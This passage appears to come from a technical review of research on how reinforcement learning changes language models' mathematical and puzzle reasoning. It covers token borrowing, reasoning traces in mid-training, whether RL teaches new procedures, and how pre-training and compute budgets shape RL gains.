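Copying the RL model's visible habits made the base model worse. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at the start of certain new sections cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Under another rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. These results fit the idea that timing matters, but they do not show that RL teaches only timing. Zhang and colleagues suggest a better test, which would take only reflective words from the RL model, insert them where that model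 would, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts them equally often.

### Why borrowing tokens still depends on RL

The 90.5 per cent figure depends on a model that has already been through RL. The combined method runs that model at every step to find where its choice of token differs from the base model's and which token to use instead. It replaced about one token in 25, or roughly 250 in an average response of about 6,200 tokens. Each replacement also affected everything the base model generated afterwards. These few replacements may therefore improve results a great deal without showing that the base model could have found the same tokens on its own.

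Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's own confidence gave some indication of where RL had changed the token probabilities most. Choosing the right token at those positions was harder, and none of their methods did it well without the RL model.

Borrowing tokens also avoided some of the loss of variety that RL can cause in a model's answers. With 256 attempts at each problem, the combined method solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, the RL model 61.4 and the base model 61.6. The lead over the RL model was statistically significant, and the lead over the base model was just short of significance. RL had therefore changed some token choices in ways that were useful even without that loss of variety. The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but the combined method uses more computation because it runs two models at once.

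### Reconciling the two sets of experiments

An opening recovered all of the RL gain in one paper's main result and about a third in the other's. Problem difficulty explains part of the difference. For Olmo-3-7B, recovery fell from 109 per cent on MATH-500 to between 49 and 60 per cent on AIME. A model that starts carefully can often finish an easier problem, but it has more chances to make a mistake later in a harder one.

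Difficulty cannot explain everything, because the opening helped Qwen3-14B as much as RL did even on the 2024 AIME. The opening raised the model's score from 10.1 to 30.0 per cent, while the RL version scored 26.6 per cent. But Wang and colleagues trained that version for only 300 steps, on MATH problems and with attempts of at most 4,096 tokens. A longer RL run on harder problems would produce a higher score for the opening to match.

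The starting score also matters. Both teams used Qwen3-4B-Base, but with different prompts and token limits. On MATH-500, it scored 54.9 per cent in the better of Wang and colleagues' two setups and 71.1 per cent in Zhang and colleagues'. The best opening that Wang and colleagues found for the first setup raised the score to 71.5 per cent, about the same as Zhang and colleagues' starting score. A well-chosen prompt may therefore provide some of the same benefit as an opening, leaving less for the opening to add.

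The two accounts of where RL changes a model are also compatible. Wang and colleagues found that the largest change per token was at the start and later changes were small on average. That average can stay small even if RL changes the model's top choice for one token in 25, and these changes add up over thousands of tokens.

None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. However, borrowing tokens from an RL-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B recovered 86.5 per cent of the gain on MATH-500. Fixed openings seem to work only when earlier training has taught the model to follow them with good reasoning, whereas an RL-trained model can supply better tokens throughout the answer.

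### The reasoning traces inside a base model

All of these comparisons treat the base model as a model without RL, but its training data may include text from other models that were trained with RL. Other models wrote the reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues counted 148,607 of these traces in the 10-billion-token mix and found that 82.5 per cent began with "Okay", the same word that made the finished base model reason well.

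Ettinger and colleagues list nine sets of such text, totalling about 8.3 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens. One set of 1.87 billion tokens comes from QwQ, the Alibaba reasoning model that also supplied OpenThinker3-7B's training examples. Another set of about the same size includes Open-R1-Math-220k, a collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A smaller set comes from the Gemini reasoning model behind the s1 experiment. For the new sets, the Olmo team prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, to demonstrate skills such as recovering from an error or working backwards from an answer.

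QwQ and R1 had both been through RL, and o4-mini belongs to the line of reasoning models that began with o1. GPT-4.1 is a general model outside that line. Ettinger and colleagues do not give the training history of every model that contributed text, so the exact share from RL-trained models is uncertain, but it is clearly large enough to matter. Part of Olmo-3-7B's mid-training was a form of distillation, because it trained the model to imitate RL-trained models before its own RL began.

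This data also improved the base model. In one test, the Olmo team removed the reasoning traces and instruction data but kept the total number of tokens the same, and the average maths score was 43.1, compared with 48.7 when the data was included. Even a small amount of reasoning data can create a cue. Reasoning traces made up only 0.55 per cent of the last training stage of SmolLM3-3B, another open model, but changing "Okay" to "Chicken" in them raised accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening from 1.1 to 11.7 per cent.

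Other developers also include reasoning examples in mid-training data. The mid-training data for *KORMo* (2025), a Korean model, includes traces from QwQ-32B. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a mid-training set in which every example contains explicit reasoning. For models like these, "without RL" can mean that the model itself had no RL, or that neither it nor any model that produced its training data did. The opening-token results for Olmo-3-7B support only the first claim.

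Results from before mid-training more cleanly separate the effect of ordinary text from that of reasoning traces. The web pages in Olmo 3's pre-training data run only to late 2024, just before DeepSeek released R1, so they can contain very little text from openly available reasoning models. Wang and colleagues found that the "Okay" opening already improved accuracy before mid-training, although the benefit grew during it. The most likely continuation was "Okay, so I'm not sure" before mid-training and "Okay, let's see" afterward. The model had apparently learned from ordinary text to associate "Okay" with thinking aloud, and the reasoning traces then strengthened the association.

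OLMo 2 is a second case. Mao and colleagues studied the November 2024 version, whose mid-training data also predates R1. Random rewards did little for the model at the end of pre-training, but produced large gains in some runs once mid-training had begun. Next-token training on ordinary worked examples can therefore make a skill easy to bring out with later training, without text from R1 or its successors, at least for arithmetic word problems.

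## Whether reinforcement learning can teach skills the base model lacks

If a well-chosen opening or a few hundred tokens bring out most of RL's gain, the model must already have had much of the ability. RL might still teach something new in other conditions, but whether it does depends on what counts as new. A new skill could be any of three things:

- A new fact is information that the model cannot work out, such as what a made-up function called func_16 does to a string of letters.
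- A new elementary step is an operation that the model cannot perform even when a problem asks for nothing else.
- A new procedure is a combination of steps that the model can perform separately but does not put together.

"Cannot" has to mean "practically never does", because a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

RL with a right-or-wrong reward is a poor way to teach facts. The model has to guess the fact before training can reinforce it, and a wrong guess rules out very little. For example, if func_16 turns one five-letter string into another, there are nearly 12 million possible outputs. The main experiments on new procedures teach the facts through imitation before RL begins, which avoids this problem but leaves untested whether RL could have taught them. The evidence so far on elementary steps is mostly negative, and nearly all the positive results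 concern procedures.

### Long training and small improvements

With ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made an early claim that RL can widen the range of problems a model solves. They argued that RL has to run for a long time before the model solves problems that the base model fails even with heavy sampling. A later version, ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 updates. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles, on which the base model did badly. The puzzles come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks with checkable answers.

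If a model solves a problem after RL that the base model failed in every sample, RL may have taught it a new skill or, as in the earlier 20-step example, only made familiar steps more reliable. Gradual gains in reliability can look like a sudden breakthrough. On a task with ten independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 50 to 70 per cent raises success on the whole task only from 0.1 to 3 per cent. Success reaches 35 per cent when each step is 90 per cent accurate, and 90 per cent when each step is 99 per cent accurate.

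ProRL's training makes this objection hard to answer. As Sun and colleagues point out, the evidence that RL finds new strategies often comes from large mixed collections of tasks, where it is difficult to tell what the model learned or from which examples. An experiment would be more convincing if researchers confirmed that the model could already do each step, or checked every step of its solutions before and after RL.

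### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string in a fixed way, and gave them meaningless names so that a model could not guess what the functions did. For example, if func_15 reversed a string and func_16 removed its vowels, then func_16(func_15("stone")) would be "nts".

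The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions. The model wrote solutions with the definitions in view, and they then fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. From then on, it saw only the functions' names. Next, they trained one copy of this model with RL on single functions, another with RL on pairs, and a third with rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct attempts, as STaR does. The test combined functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

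| Second stage of training | Correct on two functions | Correct on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first row is the best reply to the objection about small improvements. RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent. If solving a pair took only two such steps, the model should have solved about 81 per cent of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25 per cent. The estimate is rough, since the second function has to work on whatever string the first one produces, but the gap is large. The model evidently hadn't fully learned how to combine functions, and RL on pairs taught it much of what it lacked. Accuracy on combinations of four functions also rose from 1 to 15 per cent, although the model had trained on no more than two at a time.

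After RL on pairs, the model also made different mistakes. It much less often ignored one of the functions or misread how they fitted together, and in 55 per cent of the remaining failures it got a single function wrong.

The model already solved about 5 per cent of the three-function problems before RL on pairs. But Yuan and colleagues found large gains on harder combinations that the starting model almost never solved, even with many attempts. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. A model that had practised combining only string functions solved 35 per cent of three-level Countdown problems if it had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

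Researchers disagree about whether RL has to reward combinations of skills directly. Wang, Li and colleagues found that training on single operations was enough to improve performance on longer expressions in their invented arithmetic. Models have seen many arithmetic expressions, so they may already have known how to work through longer ones. Llama's first stage of fine-tuning, by contrast, may have taught it to stop after one function. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of maths problems, RL on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but the models nearly always failed when a problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the training never rewarded combining the skills.

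### Sudden success after long failure

Llama sometimes succeeded on pairs, which gave RL successes to reinforce. Sun and colleagues looked for problems that a model never solved. They turned Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010, into a small programming language. Robots arrive carrying strips of coloured tape, and the program must accept or reject each robot. A program has two kinds of parts. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and chooses the robot's route by that colour, and a "painter" adds a colour to the end. The prompt explains these rules. Since both the language and the puzzles were new, the model could not have memorised any solutions.

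In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote no fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle. GRPO made no progress, because every attempt got the same reward of zero.

The researchers next gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then resumed training from a checkpoint in this warm-up phase, again rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100 per cent, and the model also solved the 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after long training.

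Partial credit may have worked by getting the model to write a correct program very rarely instead of never. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would give a correct program about every 13 steps. GRPO could then make such programs more common. But because the researchers tracked only whole programs and test cases, the sudden jump may still reflect gradual improvement in several parts of the solution.

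Training on easier puzzles first could replace partial credit, but only some easier puzzles worked. After some basic puzzles, the researchers trained one copy of the model to match more general colour patterns, and another to read the tape as a binary number and compare it with a target. The two kinds of puzzle were about equally hard. The first copy went on to master the original family almost completely, while the second made little progress. In a harder family, even partial credit never led to a fully correct program.

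The same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It trained on problems that each had one complication, such as gravity or a moving container. Afterwards it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two complications, compared with almost none before RL. Sun and colleagues think that combining skills is easier in programming than in maths because a program can merge two modules.

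RL had much less effect when the test needed a different idea. In some problems, for example, a ball's starting position and speed made it repeat the same path, and the model could exploit this only by noticing the pattern. Its success rate on these problems stayed near zero. *OMEGA* likewise found that accuracy stayed near zero on most maths problems that needed a new kind of solution. These failures are the closest evidence on whether RL can teach new elementary steps, although a problem that needs a new idea may also need a new combination of old steps.

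### Learning shortcuts from single steps

The enormous pretraining datasets for Llama and Qwen almost certainly included nested functions and pattern-matching programs. RL might therefore have made an existing way of combining steps more common instead of teaching a new one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on text they generated.

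The text uses 20 letters and a list of rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. Suppose that *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. The rules also work backwards, so the model can reduce *ndiq* to *a* in three steps:

ndiq → qiq → qs → a

The model was pre-trained on long, random chains of steps with no goal. Each step applied one rule to a string, in either direction. In RL, the model was given a string to reduce and was rewarded for ending on the right letter in the required format.

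Answers were limited to 256 tokens. On the easiest of five difficulty levels, an ordinary solution fitted within the limit. On the others, it was one to four steps too long, so the model had to find shortcuts. It could do two successive reductions in one line, such as *nds* → *a*, which skips *qs*, or two separate reductions at once, such as *ndiq* → *qs*. Pre-training contained no shortcuts of either kind. The reward did not depend on following the rules, so the model could also earn it by inventing a false shortcut.

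The pre-trained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at the easiest level, three at the second, one at the third, and none at the two hardest. After RL on only the three easiest levels, it solved problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts.

The researchers knew every rule, so they could check whether each line was valid. Early in RL, the model succeeded mostly by using single rules. Shortcuts that combined successive reductions became more common after about 5,000 updates, and by about 12,500 updates they outnumbered single reductions. By the end, most of the shortcuts were ones the model had already used earlier in training. Better reliability on single rules could not have solved these problems, because answers that used only single rules would have been too long to fit.

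However, RL still had to build on text the model was fairly likely to write. During training, a program chose each token from the model's five most likely options, so every shortcut the model discovered must have consisted of tokens it already ranked in its top five when the program chose them.

With a higher token limit, the model could in principle have solved the harder problems one rule at a time. RL taught it a shorter procedure for problems that its existing rules could already solve. In practice this can still be a new ability, since real models also have token limits. But the result resembles Shan Yang's finding that extra tokens closed much of the gap between models before and after RL.

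### Why imitating successes did less

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. It improved the model faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. The final gap was largest on the hardest problems. The fine-tuned model produced many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

GRPO can learn from failures to avoid false shortcuts. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, and two succeed. A false shortcut appears in one successful attempt and both failed ones. Whether GRPO makes it more or less likely depends on

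share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

Here the result is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so the shortcut becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning throws away the two failures. Half of the examples it keeps contain the shortcut, so the model learns to copy it along with the useful steps. This calculation leaves out details such as clipping, but it shows why a method that uses failures can do better. It might also help explain why imitation did so badly on pairs of string functions.

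GRPO's success also depended on how often reductions followed one another in the pre-training text. When they rarely did, the model developed hardly any valid shortcuts during RL, and adding more scattered reductions did not help. RL could compress a series of reductions only after the model had trained on several in a row.

To test whether a real language model could learn shortcuts in the same way, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. One of their operations, exclusive-or, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining B with itself therefore always gives 0, and combining A with that 0 gives A. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write these two simplifications as separate steps, using unfamiliar symbols for the operations. RL then rewarded only the final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

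The fine-tuned model rarely solved circuits that were too long for this limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four difficulty levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut.

RL produced operations that generalised, but only to similar cases. Variable names changed in every problem, so the model could not rely on memorised strings. It correctly applied two shortcuts that RL had required in all 42 test circuits where they were useful. It also applied a related shortcut that training had never required in seven out of nine. But it never reduced "(X and Y) or X" to "X", a simplification with a different structure, in the 11 circuits where this would have worked.

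### What changes inside the network

Researchers can also look for new skills in a model's internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to be active on a particular kind of text, such as digits or the opening of a proof.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of RL. It found 13 features whose association with reasoning was close to zero early in RL and then rose steadily. One was active on the phrase "The final answer is", one on instructions such as "Identify the condition", one on "we can write", and one on verbs such as "test" and "start". The paper concludes that RL built new reasoning behaviours from scratch.

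These features are weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper compares them with the first few RL checkpoints rather than the base model, and its autoencoder was trained on the model at the end of RL. The phrases are also common in mathematical writing, so a base model specialised in maths could almost certainly already produce them. A feature may have become more active simply because the model used the same phrase more often.

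The paper's results on difficult problems are more informative. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only on problems that the base model had failed in all of eight attempts, its average score across five maths benchmarks was 35.5, slightly below the base model's 36.1 and well below the 46.7 reached with the full training set. In another test, ten copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were each trained on a single such problem. Three never earned a meaningful reward. Of the other seven, four improved on MATH-500 and three got worse.

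RL on a problem that a model rarely solves can teach it a bad habit instead of a new skill, because its few successes may come from bad reasoning. In one case, a model got a geometry problem right by writing only the answer. After RL on that problem, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its scores on other maths tests fell.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, made a cleaner comparison by training one autoencoder on activity from the starting model and all later checkpoints. Over 600 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially. Those that became more active mostly marked arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas.

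The researchers graded answers in two ways. Strict grading required the correct answer in the trained format, while lenient grading ignored the format.

| Model | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with the amplified features turned up | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
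| After a further 2,000 steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The short run more than tripled the strict score but hardly changed the lenient one. Strengthening the features that RL had amplified, but in the starting model, had about the same effect as the RL run, so much of the early gain came from presenting answers in the required format. The longer run also raised the lenient score by about 11 points from its own baseline of 30.0 per cent, which suggests some improvement in reasoning. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the test had about 120 problems, so chance could account for much of that gain.

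Du and colleagues examined 29 GSM8K problems that a related maths model solved after RL, but that its base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved each of them at least once in 64 sampled attempts, so RL had made correct answers more likely on these problems without extending what the model could solve.

Du and colleagues also found features that the RL model needed for arithmetic. Switching them off cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, but turning them up in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the base model. The RL model may have learned to sustain calculations that the base model could only start.

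*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that RL created far fewer features specific to the trained model than supervised fine-tuning did, and mostly changed the strength of existing features. RL could still teach a new procedure this way, because a model can use the same features in a new order, much as Llama learned to combine string functions that themselves stayed the same.

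### How far the results carry over

In the clearest successes, the models could already do the basic steps, and the training made early progress possible. The string-function models trained on pairs, the tape-puzzle models got partial credit or easier puzzles of a similar kind, and the rewriting models got problems short enough to solve with single rules. RL usually failed when the model had no way to get its first successes or when the test needed an idea with a different structure. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that RL can build new procedures than that it can supply missing elementary steps.

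They also help explain why Yue and colleagues found few newly solved problems in ordinary RL. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the base models could already solve most of the benchmark problems given enough attempts, so RL put little pressure on them to develop anything new. Mixing many kinds of problem also slows learning on each one. The tape-puzzle model needed about 450 steps on a single family of problems before its breakthrough. If that family had made up only 1 per cent of the training problems, and nothing else had helped, the same amount of practice would have taken about 45,000 steps.

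The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. The tasks were also unusual in that the researchers could list the basic steps, generate as many problems as they needed and check answers exactly. In science or software engineering, nobody has a complete list of the steps, and a checker may reward a flawed solution. The leading laboratories have stronger base models and run RL on a much larger scale, which could make useful combinations of skills easier to find. But their models have also been trained on far more examples of people combining skills, so it is harder to tell whether a procedure that appears during RL is new. In the rewriting experiment, the researchers could tell whether the shortcuts were new only because they had generated all of the pre-training text.

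## How pre-training sets what reinforcement learning can achieve

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so the results depend on how often the model succeeds when RL begins. Pre-training largely determines that initial success rate. Pre-training a large model many times would be too expensive, so three teams have studied the effect of pre-training using small models that they trained from scratch.

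### Problems just out of reach

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) wrote a program that generates arithmetic word problems. In one problem, the number of lions in a zoo depends on the number of elephants somewhere else, which in turn depends on other quantities. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and a template supplies the story. Because the program gave them every step of the solution, the researchers could count an attempt as correct only if all of its working was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

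They pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained four copies with GRPO, each on problems from a different range: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations.

On problems of the length used in pre-training, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. The model already solved nearly all of these problems by that measure, so there was almost no room to improve. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally. That training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were far too hard.

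As in the earlier 20-step example, a large gain like this can come from making familiar steps more reliable. The experiment therefore shows where RL extends the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but not whether the model learned a new way to combine steps.

In a second experiment, the team tested whether skills carry over to another type of story. Pre-training covered one type at every difficulty, from two to 20 operations. The second type appeared only in the simplest problems, with two operations, and the team varied how common these were. RL then used equal numbers of problems from both types, at every difficulty. When the second type made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data, the model failed to carry its skills over. With 1 per cent or more, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

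Zhang and colleagues call 1 per cent sparse exposure, but 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of very simple problems. A specialised topic may well make up a smaller share of a real pre-training corpus. The more useful result is that the model needed to see only the simplest problems of the new type before RL. RL could then build long solutions from steps the model had practised in another setting.

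The form of the reward mattered too. When the model was rewarded only for the final answer, it solved 5.6 per cent of the problems with 15 to 20 operations, given one attempt at each. A reward that gave 80 per cent of its weight to correct intermediate steps raised this to 9.9 per cent. Few real tasks come with a program that can check every step this way.

### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training can bring problems within a model's reach before RL starts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training (next-token training on worked solutions) and RL, with splits ranging from all mid-training to all RL. Both used problems with 11 to 14 operations.

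The best division of compute between mid-training and RL depended on the test. For problems like those in training, spending 20 per cent of the compute on RL gave the highest accuracy on a single attempt. For longer problems, which neither stage had covered, spending 80 per cent on RL worked better. On these, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points. A worked solution can teach steps that the model would rarely produce by itself, and RL can then train the model to use them in longer chains.

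This helps explain why some families of open models respond to RL much better than others. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which other researchers gave Llama models extra mid-training on structured reasoning. RL then worked about as well on them as on Qwen models, which had been stronger to begin with.

Developers have adopted the same approach. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calls mid-training on reasoning traces "crucial to scaling RL well" and is unsure whether any base model with little chain-of-thought ability still exists, even at the labs. Mid-training needs a source of good solutions. A program wrote them in the word-problem experiment, but for open models they often come from other models already trained with RL.

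### Chess as a smaller version of the whole process

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure the effect of pre-training more systematically. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only moves, each written as four tokens.

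Here, a chain of thought is a list of ways a chess game might continue. For SFT, the team sampled lines of play from one of its pre-trained models, arranged them as a tree, and wrote the tree out as text followed by the best line. The team then ran RL on chess puzzles with a single correct solution. The model received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

The main analysis covers 36 combinations of model size and amount of pre-training, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each received the same SFT, then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of GRPO. RL raised accuracy on a single attempt throughout. It had much less effect on pass@16, which stayed nearly flat in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised pass@16 more than RL did.

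### A formula for accuracy after RL

Shen and colleagues found that a model's loss at the end of pre-training predicts how well it will do after RL. A second quantity, the rate at which accuracy rises during RL, depends mainly on the number of pre-training tokens. They combined the two in one formula:

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- L is the pre-training loss, measured on human games that the model had not seen.
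- C is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.
- f(L) is the accuracy the model should reach at the reference amount.
- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pre-training tokens.
- g(N, T) is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

For puzzles of medium difficulty, the fitted version of the first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

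If longer pre-training lowers the loss from 0.55 to 0.50, the predicted accuracy at the reference compute rises from 14 to 24 per cent. If g is 0.05 for the model with the lower loss, a tenth of the reference compute would give 19 per cent, because the bracket equals −1 and the formula subtracts 5 points.

The second term is g = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N, where T is the number of pre-training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and a, b and c are fitted constants. When the researchers refitted the formula with one model size left out at a time, b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, and c between 0.004 and 0.014. Ten times as many pre-training tokens therefore add 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters add 0.4 to 1.4 points.

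To test the formula, the researchers left out each of the 36 runs in turn and predicted its accuracy from the others. The typical error was 1.9 points of accuracy when they also had to predict the pre-training loss, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. The error grew to 4.8 points when they left out every run of the largest model, which is a better test of how the formula would perform on models larger than those it was fitted to.

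The formula predicts the level of accuracy better than the course of a single run. When the researchers had to predict the loss, the formula's result for the median run was less accurate than a flat line at that run's average. Some of the measured curves hardly rose, so even small errors were large relative to the rise. Accuracy during RL tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so the link between tokens and the rate of improvement also depends partly on where a run falls on that curve. A straight line fitted to the steep middle has a larger slope than one fitted to either end. On the easiest puzzles, the best models were already near the top of the curve, so their slopes were small despite their long pre-training.

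### Dividing a budget between the two stages

With a fixed compute budget, more pre-training leaves less compute for RL. Shen and colleagues estimate that each token of an RL attempt takes about 1.7 times as much compute as a token of pre-training, because the model has to generate the token, a reference copy has to score it, and training then has to update the parameters.

For the model with 20 million parameters, the best measured share of total compute for RL rose from 5 per cent to 32 per cent as the budget grew. With little compute, a poor starting model limited what RL could do. Further pre-training brought diminishing gains, so it eventually became better to use more of the compute for RL. Using the formula and letting model size grow with the budget, the researchers estimated that the best share rises from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to 28 per cent at 680 million.

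These shares are approximate, since accuracy changes very little near the best split. They also apply to accuracy on a single attempt. A developer who cared about pass@16 would give pre-training a larger share.

The team repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They pre-trained it on mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL on maths problems. Lower loss again predicted higher accuracy after RL, and accuracy rose faster in versions trained on more tokens. This suggests that the pattern extends beyond chess, but all 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so the experiment did not test the effect of model size in language models.

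### Which moves become more likely

Researchers can also examine closely what RL changes in the chess models, because they can list every legal move in a position and measure its probability. If RL only made already likely moves more likely, raising each move's probability to a fixed power, as power sampling does for whole answers, would reproduce the RL model. Shen and colleagues found that this fits only moderately well, and that the best power varies greatly between positions.

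They sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three before RL, and training made it more likely. On harder puzzles, RL more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three. But it also more often made a wrong move that the model already preferred even more likely, and left the correct one outside the top three. These opposite effects explain how RL can raise single-attempt accuracy with little change in pass@16.

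Ordinary RL can work even when the model makes a choice with a probability below 5 per cent. The result shows that RL can make a rare choice more likely, which is different from finding one that the model never makes.

RL also led the models to consider more alternative moves at each point, but they did not look further ahead and still had trouble recovering lines of more than five moves.

### Starting RL during pre-training

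If RL needs only occasional successes, it might work before pre-training ends. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this by pre-training a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality maths. They saved versions of the model along the way and trained each one with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL.

RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent in a model pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens. That is four tokens per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is about 20. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, although the RL-only model had never trained on the worked solutions used for SFT.

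However, the early results were unreliable. An earlier post by the same team, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), reports that for model versions with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some runs improved greatly and others did not improve at all, depending on the random seed. The researchers ran four seeds for these versions and reported the best. A good and a bad run could earn almost identical rewards during training but perform very differently on new problems, so some of the models had probably learned superficial patterns.

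RL was also less effective on the harder MATH problems, where it improved on the base model but did not catch up with SFT. To address this, Bansal and colleagues tried a larger model with 4 billion parameters, which started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. They also tried adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning, which made the gain from RL much larger, and RL then matched SFT. In the chess formula, too, the rate of improvement depends more on tokens than on parameters, and the maths experiment shows that the content of the tokens also matters.

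These results are compatible with the chess study, in which starting RL early brought little benefit, because the two teams asked different questions. Bansal and colleagues trained each version until it stopped improving and asked whether RL helped, while Shen and colleagues fixed the total compute and asked whether RL helped more than the pre-training it replaced. An early model can gain 16 points from RL and still end up worse than it would have with more pre-training. GSM8K is also fairly easy for a model whose pre-training was a fifth maths, whereas a single wrong move in a chess puzzle means no reward.

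Bansal and colleagues also found that RL applied directly to the base model raised pass@32, while RL after SFT slightly lowered it. They conclude that SFT may cause the narrowing that other researchers attribute to RL. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found that models trained by RL directly from a base model also fell behind that base model at large numbers of attempts. However, they often fell behind only after more than 32 attempts, and the Qwen base models were much better prepared. A weak base model has more problems left to learn to solve, and SFT had already produced much of that improvement before RL began.

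In its most direct attempt to merge the stages, the team calculated an RL update and an SFT update at every step and averaged them. Among methods with one worked solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32 for every version, but lower accuracy on a single attempt than RL or SFT alone.

### Forecasting a single RL run

With the pre-trained model held fixed, accuracy follows a fairly regular curve as RL continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to study it and proposed this formula:

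R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the accuracy before RL, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose that a model starts at 30 per cent, has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 hours, and that B is 2.

| RL compute (hours) | Share of the total gain | Accuracy |
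|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 54% |
| 40,000 | 94% | 58% |

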